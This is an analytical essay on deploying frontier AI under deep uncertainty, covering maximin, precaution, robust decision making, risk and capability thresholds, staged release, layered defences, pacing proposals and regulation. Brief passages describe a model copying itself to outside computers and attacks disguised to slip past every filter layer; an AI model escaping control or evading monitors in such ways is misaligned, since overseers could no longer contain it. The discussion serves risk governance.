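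Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Without this condition, anyone could block anything by making up a disaster. But to call a threat realistic is to say that its probability isn't negligible, so the assessor needs at least a rough idea of that probability. This judgment matters in the developer's example. People might disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of the defect is realistic, and at that probability full deployment is the best option by a wide margin.

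The developer meets Rawls's conditions only in part. It may have no grounded probability for the defect, and a loss of 1,000 may well be unacceptable. Whether it cares little about the gains depends on what the model is for. A gain of 10 may not matter much if the model is only slightly better than one customers already have, but it matters a lot if hospitals are waiting for it. The conditions make a strong case against full deployment, which risks a loss of 1,000 to gain 4 more than staged deployment offers. They make a weaker case against staged deployment, because a developer might be able to accept a loss of 50. So someone can agree with Gardiner about full deployment and still release the model in stages.

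Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance are competing justifications for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities, while risk avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is the better basis for the precautionary principle, and that people can pay more attention to worst cases without ignoring everything else. The two attitudes can lead to different decisions if the developer learns that *p* is exactly 0.3%. Someone who disliked only the ambiguity would then have no further reason to avoid full deployment, which is worth 7.0 compared with 5.8 for staged deployment, but someone who avoided risk might still choose staged deployment.

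Other critics doubt that there is a single precautionary principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts maximin, minimax regret and, in some settings, Hurwicz's method among the forms of precaution. Because these methods can recommend different actions, telling a developer to "be precautionary" leaves much of the decision open.

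### Sunstein's objections

Maximin was popular among decision theorists for about a decade from the mid-1940s. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, his 1975 critique of Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi recalled that people then gradually realised that maximin and related rules often lead to wholly unacceptable decisions. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, likewise argued that it is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it would probably make people worse off.

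Sunstein allowed four exceptions. Two are a worst case that is fairly likely and a worst case so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the benefits. Cost-benefit analysis already gives the right answer in both, just as expected value already rules out full deployment when *p* is 1%. Another is a "fat tail", where very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones. The last is Knightian uncertainty. In his 2024 article, he discussed four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, starting with the one he found weakest.

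Some critics say the argument is trivial, because people should obviously pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability. Sunstein agrees that real decisions are rarely like this. Eliminating the worst case for climate change would raise energy prices and make many people poorer, so governments can't say they care little about what they would give up. Sunstein concludes that defenders of maximin have to show that it makes sense even when it is expensive, which means giving up Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little about the gains.

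Economists such as Richard Musgrave objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because it came with a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, even if the only alternative was certain to turn out badly, but less terribly. Sunstein replies that this example gives the probabilities, while maximin is meant for people who don't have them. He concedes that the objection can work when people know a range for the probabilities. If the developer knew that *p* was between 0.02% and 0.05%, full deployment would be worth at least 9.5, and refusing it because of the worst case would be hard to defend.

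Friedman objects that uncertainty doesn't exist because people's choices reveal probabilities. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices, about cars, strangers and strange noises. An observer could work out subjective probabilities from those choices without concluding that the dogs know the odds.

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually say something about a probability, for example that it is between 1% and 5%. He grants this but says that exotic cases do occur, including some that people are living with now. The objection still matters a great deal to the developer. If the developer knows that *p* is between 0.5% and 10%, then at every probability in that range staged deployment has a higher expected value than holding back. Using maximin would leave out the range, even though it is enough to settle the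 choice.

Sunstein thinks that even under pure uncertainty, the choice should depend on how much worse the worst case is and on what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maximin requires a ban, which seems absurd when the possible loss is so small. A society facing twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability might also spend everything it has on preventing one of them and have nothing left for a serious harm with a 90% chance of happening.

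New technology can also have extremely good outcomes of unknown probability, which Sunstein calls "miracles". A model that might cause a disaster might also help to cure a common cancer. If an unknown probability doesn't justify ignoring the disaster, it doesn't justify ignoring the cure either. A defender of maximin could answer that a permanent disaster is different, because nobody can undo an extinction, while researchers can usually still find a cure later. This is a good argument for delay, but it is weaker for patients who will die before the cure is found.

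Sunstein offers a limited defence of maximin. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case isn't too burdensome. In the developer's example, this again counts more strongly against full deployment than against staged deployment.

### Dangers on both sides

The developer's table makes maximin look easier to use than it usually is, because holding back is always worth exactly 0 in the table. Sunstein's older complaint about the precautionary principle, made in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. When both acting and holding back could lead to disaster, a principle of avoiding possible disasters gives no guidance.

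Suppose the developer's model is very good at finding security holes, so that holding back a sound model would leave companies open to attacks that cause a loss of 60. The worst outcomes are then −1,000 for full deployment, −50 for staged deployment and −60 for holding back. Staged deployment is now the maximin choice. The choice changes because the developer no longer assumes that inaction is safe, even though it has learned nothing new about the defect.

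The same problem arises on a much larger scale in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which considers whether governments should sign a treaty to stop work that brings superintelligence closer. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign. If governments wrongly stop, they risk losing economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind any country that ignores the treaty. On this list, extinction is by far the worst outcome, so maximin favours signing. But if a country that ignored the treaty could build an uncontrollable system by itself, extinction would be possible either way. Maximin could then no longer decide between the options, and governments would have to ask how much the treaty reduced the probability of extinction.

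The objection that precaution leads to paralysis is strongest against extreme versions of the principle. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) quotes one that would prohibit a possibly harmful activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Testing cannot prove this about a language model. Kaivanto defends a weaker version, which requires people to consider the harm of wrongly blocking an innovation as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it. A weak version of the "innovation principle", which industry groups have promoted as a counterweight to precaution, has the same requirement, so the two weak versions are compatible.

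In Kaivanto's model, the best policy depends on the ratio of these two expected costs. Regulators should block the innovation if the expected cost of wrongly blocking it is much lower than that of wrongly allowing it, and allow it if the expected cost of wrongly blocking it is much higher. Otherwise, they should wait and monitor, for example by allowing a limited trial. For the developer, the expected cost of wrongly blocking full deployment is 10(1 − *p*) and that of wrongly allowing it is 1,000*p*. Staged deployment is best when the ratio of the first to the second is between about 0.08 and 2.4.

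Kaivanto also found that this middle range disappears when the available evidence can't distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones. Regulators should then block or allow the innovation, whichever would be the less serious mistake, because waiting for such evidence wouldn't help them decide. The developer therefore needs to justify the 6 and −50 in the table. If a defective model would behave perfectly with the first thousand customers and fail only later, the staged release would mostly postpone the loss.

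### Robust decision making

All these methods start with a fixed set of options and look for the best one. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed an alternative called robust decision making, which looks for a plan that does acceptably well under many different assumptions and tries to improve it where it fails. As Farber describes it, the process has roughly these steps:

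1. Analysts collect some candidate plans and a range of plausible values for everything they are unsure about.
2. A computer model works out how each plan performs under each combination of values. There may be a few hundred combinations or several hundred thousand.
3. The analysts look for plans that do well in many of these futures, and use data mining to find out what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
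4. They redesign the plans to deal with those weaknesses and run the model again.
5. They show the decision makers which weaknesses remain.

This resembles a stress test, but the analysts also include favourable futures, so that a plan can fail by being too cautious.

The developer can do a very small version of this with 12 futures, which combine four probabilities of a defect (0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%) with three levels of harm from a defect (a tenth of the values in the original table, the same values, and ten times those values). Suppose the developer considers an option acceptable in a future if its expected value is within 5 of the best option's.

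| Option | Acceptable in | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 4 of 12 futures | Wherever the defect is fairly likely or the harm is large, unless the other is low enough to compensate |
| Staged deployment | 9 of 12 futures | A 20% chance of a defect with normal or tenfold harm, and a 5% chance with tenfold harm |
| Holding back | 6 of 12 futures | Mostly where the defect is unlikely or fairly harmless |

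The analysts can now try to fix the three cases in which staged deployment fails. If the developer could start with fewer users and shut the model down faster, a sound model would be worth 5 instead of 6, and a defect would cause a loss of 5 instead of 50, before adjusting for larger or smaller harm. This version is acceptable in 11 of the 12 futures and fails only when the probability of a defect is 20% and the harm is ten times larger. The developer has found a better option without deciding which probability is right, and it knows that evidence for that combination should make it stop.

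An option that is acceptable in 11 of 12 futures doesn't necessarily have an 11 in 12 chance of success, because nobody has shown that the futures are equally likely. The choice of futures also affects which option does better. With all 12, holding back does better than full deployment. If the analysts leave out the four with tenfold harm, full deployment is acceptable in four of the remaining eight and holding back in only three. As with a range of probabilities, people who want a particular result can argue about what to include, but they would have to say openly which futures they consider impossible.

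Planners use robust decision making widely for climate and disaster risks. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that the suitability of this and other standard decision methods for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) is still "largely untested". They consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit because it struggles with high uncertainty and with harms that are hard to quantify. They list the choice of a better method for deployment decisions as an open problem and don't claim that robust decision making solves it.

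Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a more enthusiastic case for acting without first predicting the future. People who insist on a prediction either can't agree on one or do badly when the one they agree on turns out wrong. Mengesha thinks that AI companies' safety policies are fairly good at controlling each company's own releases but neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers without being able to improve itself further, and it isn't clear who would then have to do what.

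Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Even if the participants disagreed about how likely a scenario was, they could discover that two of them were each relying on the other to shut the system down. Experiments on climate cooperation that Mengesha cites offer some evidence that this kind of openness would help. Participants who didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped investing enough to avoid it, even when they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. But companies may be reluctant to publish plans that would limit their freedom in a crisis.

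*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar thinking to national strategy. It argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and on keeping its long-term options open, rather than on winning a race or slowing one down. The paper offers advice about the direction of policy and doesn't test whether the computer-assisted method works for AI.

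To run the full method, a developer would need a model that calculates the consequences of each plan. Engineers planning flood defences have one, because they know roughly how much water a wall of a given height will hold back. The developer's 12 futures use a single formula with two uncertain inputs, and the formula assumes that a smaller release reduces the harm by a known amount. That amount actually depends on how quickly staff would notice a problem, whether the harm could spread beyond the first users, and whether someone could steal the model. A computer could run a hundred thousand combinations of guesses about these factors in a few minutes, but a plan that did well in all of them could still fail if the formula left out the way the harm actually happened.

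## Deployment rules that do not depend on a probability

A developer that can't model the consequences of a release can still commit in advance to a simple rule, such as adding specified safeguards before it releases any model with a given dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

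### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Other industries often use a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

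Under a capability threshold, a model needs more safeguards if it can do a specified task, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent. Testers can check whether a model has that capability much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. A developer can apply the same limit to deaths from cyberattacks and deaths from biological weapons, whereas two capability thresholds might allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Setting the limit in advance also stops a company from deciding that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough to make that easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk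 thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a system.

Choosing the limit is hard too. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A limit also means little unless it specifies which harms count towards it. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If an AI developer divided misuse into ten kinds and kept the same limit for each, it could accept ten times as much risk in total.

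### Where the probability goes

Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. It estimates that five groups a year make a serious attempt, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The model can then add at most 2 in 100,000 to each group's chance, which would triple it. So the developer sets a capability threshold that requires extra safeguards for any model that would more than triple a group's chance of success.

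Testers can now look for that ability, for example by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. They can ignore the number of groups, because the threshold already takes it into account. But if there are actually 50 groups, the model should be allowed to add only 2 in a million to each group's chance, an increase of a fifth. The test results would be the same, but the developer's threshold would be far too lenient.

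A capability threshold therefore moves the judgement of probability from the day of release to the day someone sets the threshold. People can then make the judgement calmly, before a finished model and its expected revenue are at stake. But the judgement becomes hard to see and can go out of date as attackers and defences change. In many cases, nobody may have made it at all. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. Ziosi and colleagues made much the same criticism in 2026.

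In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing the type of threshold based on what people know. They would use numerical estimates where the data allow it, as in much of cybersecurity, then tiers based on detailed scenarios, and capability tiers only where neither works. One of their reasons is that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since testers may fail to elicit some of its abilities.

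### What the 2026 frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses this threshold make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with a "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". In both cases, a capability test triggers the rule, but someone still has to judge the remaining risk before the model can be deployed, using the words "significantly" and "sufficiently" rather than a numerical limit.

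The trigger can also be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

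That month, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its new policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. GovAI thinks honesty about such constraints is, on balance, better than commitments a company won't keep.

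When competitors are close behind, a developer may argue from marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this baseline keeps moving. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the existing risk, each increase looks small, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. Koessler and colleagues also warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. As partial protection, Anthropic's policy requires the company to say when it thinks the absolute risk is significant, and requires its board and a separate oversight trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

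### Staged deployment

Releasing a model in stages can replace uncertainty with observed frequencies. Suppose the developer with a billion requests a day starts with 1% of them, or 10 million a day, and its monitoring detects one failure in ten.

| Failure rate | Chance of noticing a failure in the first week | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1,000 |
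| 1 in 100 million | 7% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.07% | 0.1 |

A week at 1% would almost certainly reveal the most common of these faults, and the developer could withdraw the model after a few dozen failures. That week would probably miss the other two. Missing them hardly matters if each failure is a rude answer, but if each is a catastrophe, even the rarest fault would cause one about every ten days after full release, with almost no warning from the first stage.

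The method works best for Knightian uncertainty about harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. It can also reveal harms that nobody listed, if staff read complaints that don't fit any of their categories. In cybersecurity, Caputo and colleagues expect minor damage to give useful warning of major damage, because attackers will probably exploit weak systems before they can break into well-defended ones.

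The first users can also be unrepresentative. A release to vetted companies shows little about what criminals will do with the model. A developer that withdraws a model can't take back a weapon design someone has already obtained from it, or a stolen copy of the model itself. Staging the release does nothing about dangers that arise before it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the example of a thief who takes a company's research ideas and uses them to build something dangerous, even if the company never releases a dangerous model.

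### Safety margins and layers of defence

Engineers often handle bounded uncertainty by leaving a margin. They can design a bridge for three times the heaviest load they expect because they can measure both the load and the bridge's strength in tonnes. AI developers have no such common unit. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" in computing power, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. After a year, the company disclosed that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions and judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly. If an ability appears suddenly, a margin measured in computing power may provide no protection.

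Another approach uses several defences, so that a harm has to get past all of them. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers against misuse: controls on who gets which kind of access, filters that immediately check requests and answers, slower monitoring that analyses them in more detail, and a later search for successful attacks, followed by quick repairs.

If each of four layers of defence misses one attack in ten and the layers fail independently, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 1% of attacks use a disguise that no layer detects, perhaps because the developer trained all its filters on similar examples, about 1 attack in 100 succeeds. A fifth layer of the same kind would then cut the success rate only from 1.01% to 1.00%, rather than tenfold as it would if all the failures were independent. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*,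 note that an attack that works on one model can also work on others with a similar design. A developer would therefore gain more from a different kind of defence, such as a limit on how many actions an agent can take without human approval, than from another filter.

Layers can also stop harms that nobody has imagined. An agent with no internet connection can't attack outside systems by any method, but in Anthropic's hacking tests the connection was sometimes open. Koessler and colleagues recommend several such design principles, including that systems should fail safely. For an agent, this could mean stopping whenever its monitor stops working.

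OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes reports on how well such layers work. A group of company leaders reviews these reports before judging the residual risk. The group should also ask what could defeat all the layers at once, because the layers' individual success rates don't show this.

### When waiting is worth it

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. Take the developer whose model has a 5% probability of a severe defect and whose staged deployment has an expected value of 3.2. Before deploying, it could spend a month searching for a severe defect and hold the model back if it finds one.

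| Chance that the search would find the defect | Best choice if the search finds nothing | Expected value, before the cost of waiting | Gain from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Staged deployment | 3.20 | 0 |
| 50% | Staged deployment | 4.45 | 1.25 |
| 90% | Staged deployment | 5.45 | 2.25 |
| 99% | Full deployment | 9.00 | 5.80 |

If the benefits lost during the month come to 2, the search needs a better than 80% chance of finding the defect to be worthwhile. If the developer would proceed with the staged release whatever the search found, perhaps because a competitor was about to release a similar model, the gain from searching would be zero.

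A developer can also use the time to make a model safer instead of learning how safe it is. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for a delay it announced on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay.

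Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. Until it ends, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that would initially set such a period at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay would postpone them by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods would have a larger effect if developers applied them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126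 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

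The two analyses share a model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. Still, there is reason to expect short delays because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might give "an extra year or two".

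In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85. Häggström thinks the driver should stop. But stopping helps only if the fog might lift or the driver gets out to look for the edge. A long pause in which nobody learned anything would only postpone the danger, while a short one could be valuable if it led to a discovery that changed what the developer did next. The estimate of two or three days doesn't count the theft that six weeks of security work may prevent. The 14 days would be most useful if Anthropic tested the new model during them and kept it out of research for longer if the results were bad.

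### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues approve of using computing power as a first filter, but not to judge whether a model is safe to release. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to modelling how each systemic risk could lead to harm and estimating its probability and severity. The Code accepts estimates in words as well as numbers, so a developer can meet this commitment without a measured probability. Kolt and colleagues point out that the Act defines systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which leaves out much of what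 makes complex systems dangerous.

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027 and require frontier developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million to report such incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

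Developers can comply with reporting duties without estimating any probabilities. A regulator could eventually use the reports to estimate some, since it will hear from every company and notice patterns that no single company could. To calculate rates, it would also need to know how much each model was used and in what settings. The audits will cover developers whose problems never become incidents, but an auditor can only check a framework against dangers that someone has thought of.

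A company's internal rules can differ from its legal ones. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The company also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it says may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal limits on computing power.

### Learning from harm or preventing it

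Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that laws based on risk management can't prevent harm from outcomes that nobody can know in advance. Generative AI keeps adapting, and people use it within poorly understood social systems. Howell therefore considers some harm inevitable while society learns. She recommends rules for particular uses instead of general ones, remedies for harm, and insurance, so that companies still have a reason to innovate.

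She is right that nobody can write a rule against a specific harm that nobody has imagined, but a general precaution can still prevent it, as with the agent that has no internet connection. Insurance also has limits. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, and Kolt and colleagues note that failures of a widely used model may be correlated. If the same fault struck thousands of businesses on the same day, their insurers might not be able to pay.

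Kolt and colleagues assume much the same lack of knowledge as Howell but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that it may be too late to intervene effectively by the time people understand what an AI system can do. They compare this to a pandemic, where closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least. On this view, the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves, because the action no longer works.

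Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too much would do far less damage than regulating it too little. If people stopped developing AI and later regretted it, they could start again, and she doubts that they would forget to. But a delay can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A year's delay that caused a million deaths by postponing cures would still save lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than about 1 in 8,000. Like Gowers's calculation, this one doesn't require an agreed probability of extinction, only some reason to think that waiting would lower it by that much.

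Howell's approach suits harms that are limited and repairable, and precaution suits those that aren't. Nobody can sort unforeseen harms this way in advance, but people can sort systems. A model that drafts letters for one company, with no access to other systems, can do only limited damage before someone switches it off. Recovery is much less likely with a model that runs power grids, or one whose weights anyone can download. Kolt and colleagues likewise expect less severe risks from systems in closed environments. A regulator could let the first kind of system learn from use and require stronger precautions for the second, without estimating how likely either is to fail.

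### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is weak, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. A developer can therefore release almost any model that nobody understands if a regulator must show that it is dangerous before blocking it, but almost none if the developer must show that it is safe.

Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make the case that their systems are safe and that third parties decide whether that case is good enough. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputed judgements under any process because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

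Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and might approve dangerous models. His colleague Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit is easier to state and doesn't require judging individual models, but it would also slow harmless research.

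There is still a good argument for putting most of the burden of proof on the developer when a failure could be irreversible. The developer chooses to create the risk, gains from the release, and knows the most about the model. But Koessler and colleagues note that governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. A developer can't reasonably be expected to prove how many terrorists are looking for help, so the government should supply that part of the case.

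The people who approve a release may not understand the safety case for it, especially if an AI system wrote much of the documentation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that they sign a statement of their understanding and support it by explaining the safety argument, predicting what would happen if conditions changed, and listing what they don't understand. The researchers designed tests of this understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

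The burden of proof is also easier to meet if the developer has to prove specific claims rather than prove that its model will never cause a catastrophe. For example, it can show that its monitoring catches a given share of deliberately planted misbehaviour, that staff can withdraw the model from every customer within an hour, and that outside experts failed to steal its weights. A regulator could require these demonstrations before release and repeat them without warning afterwards.
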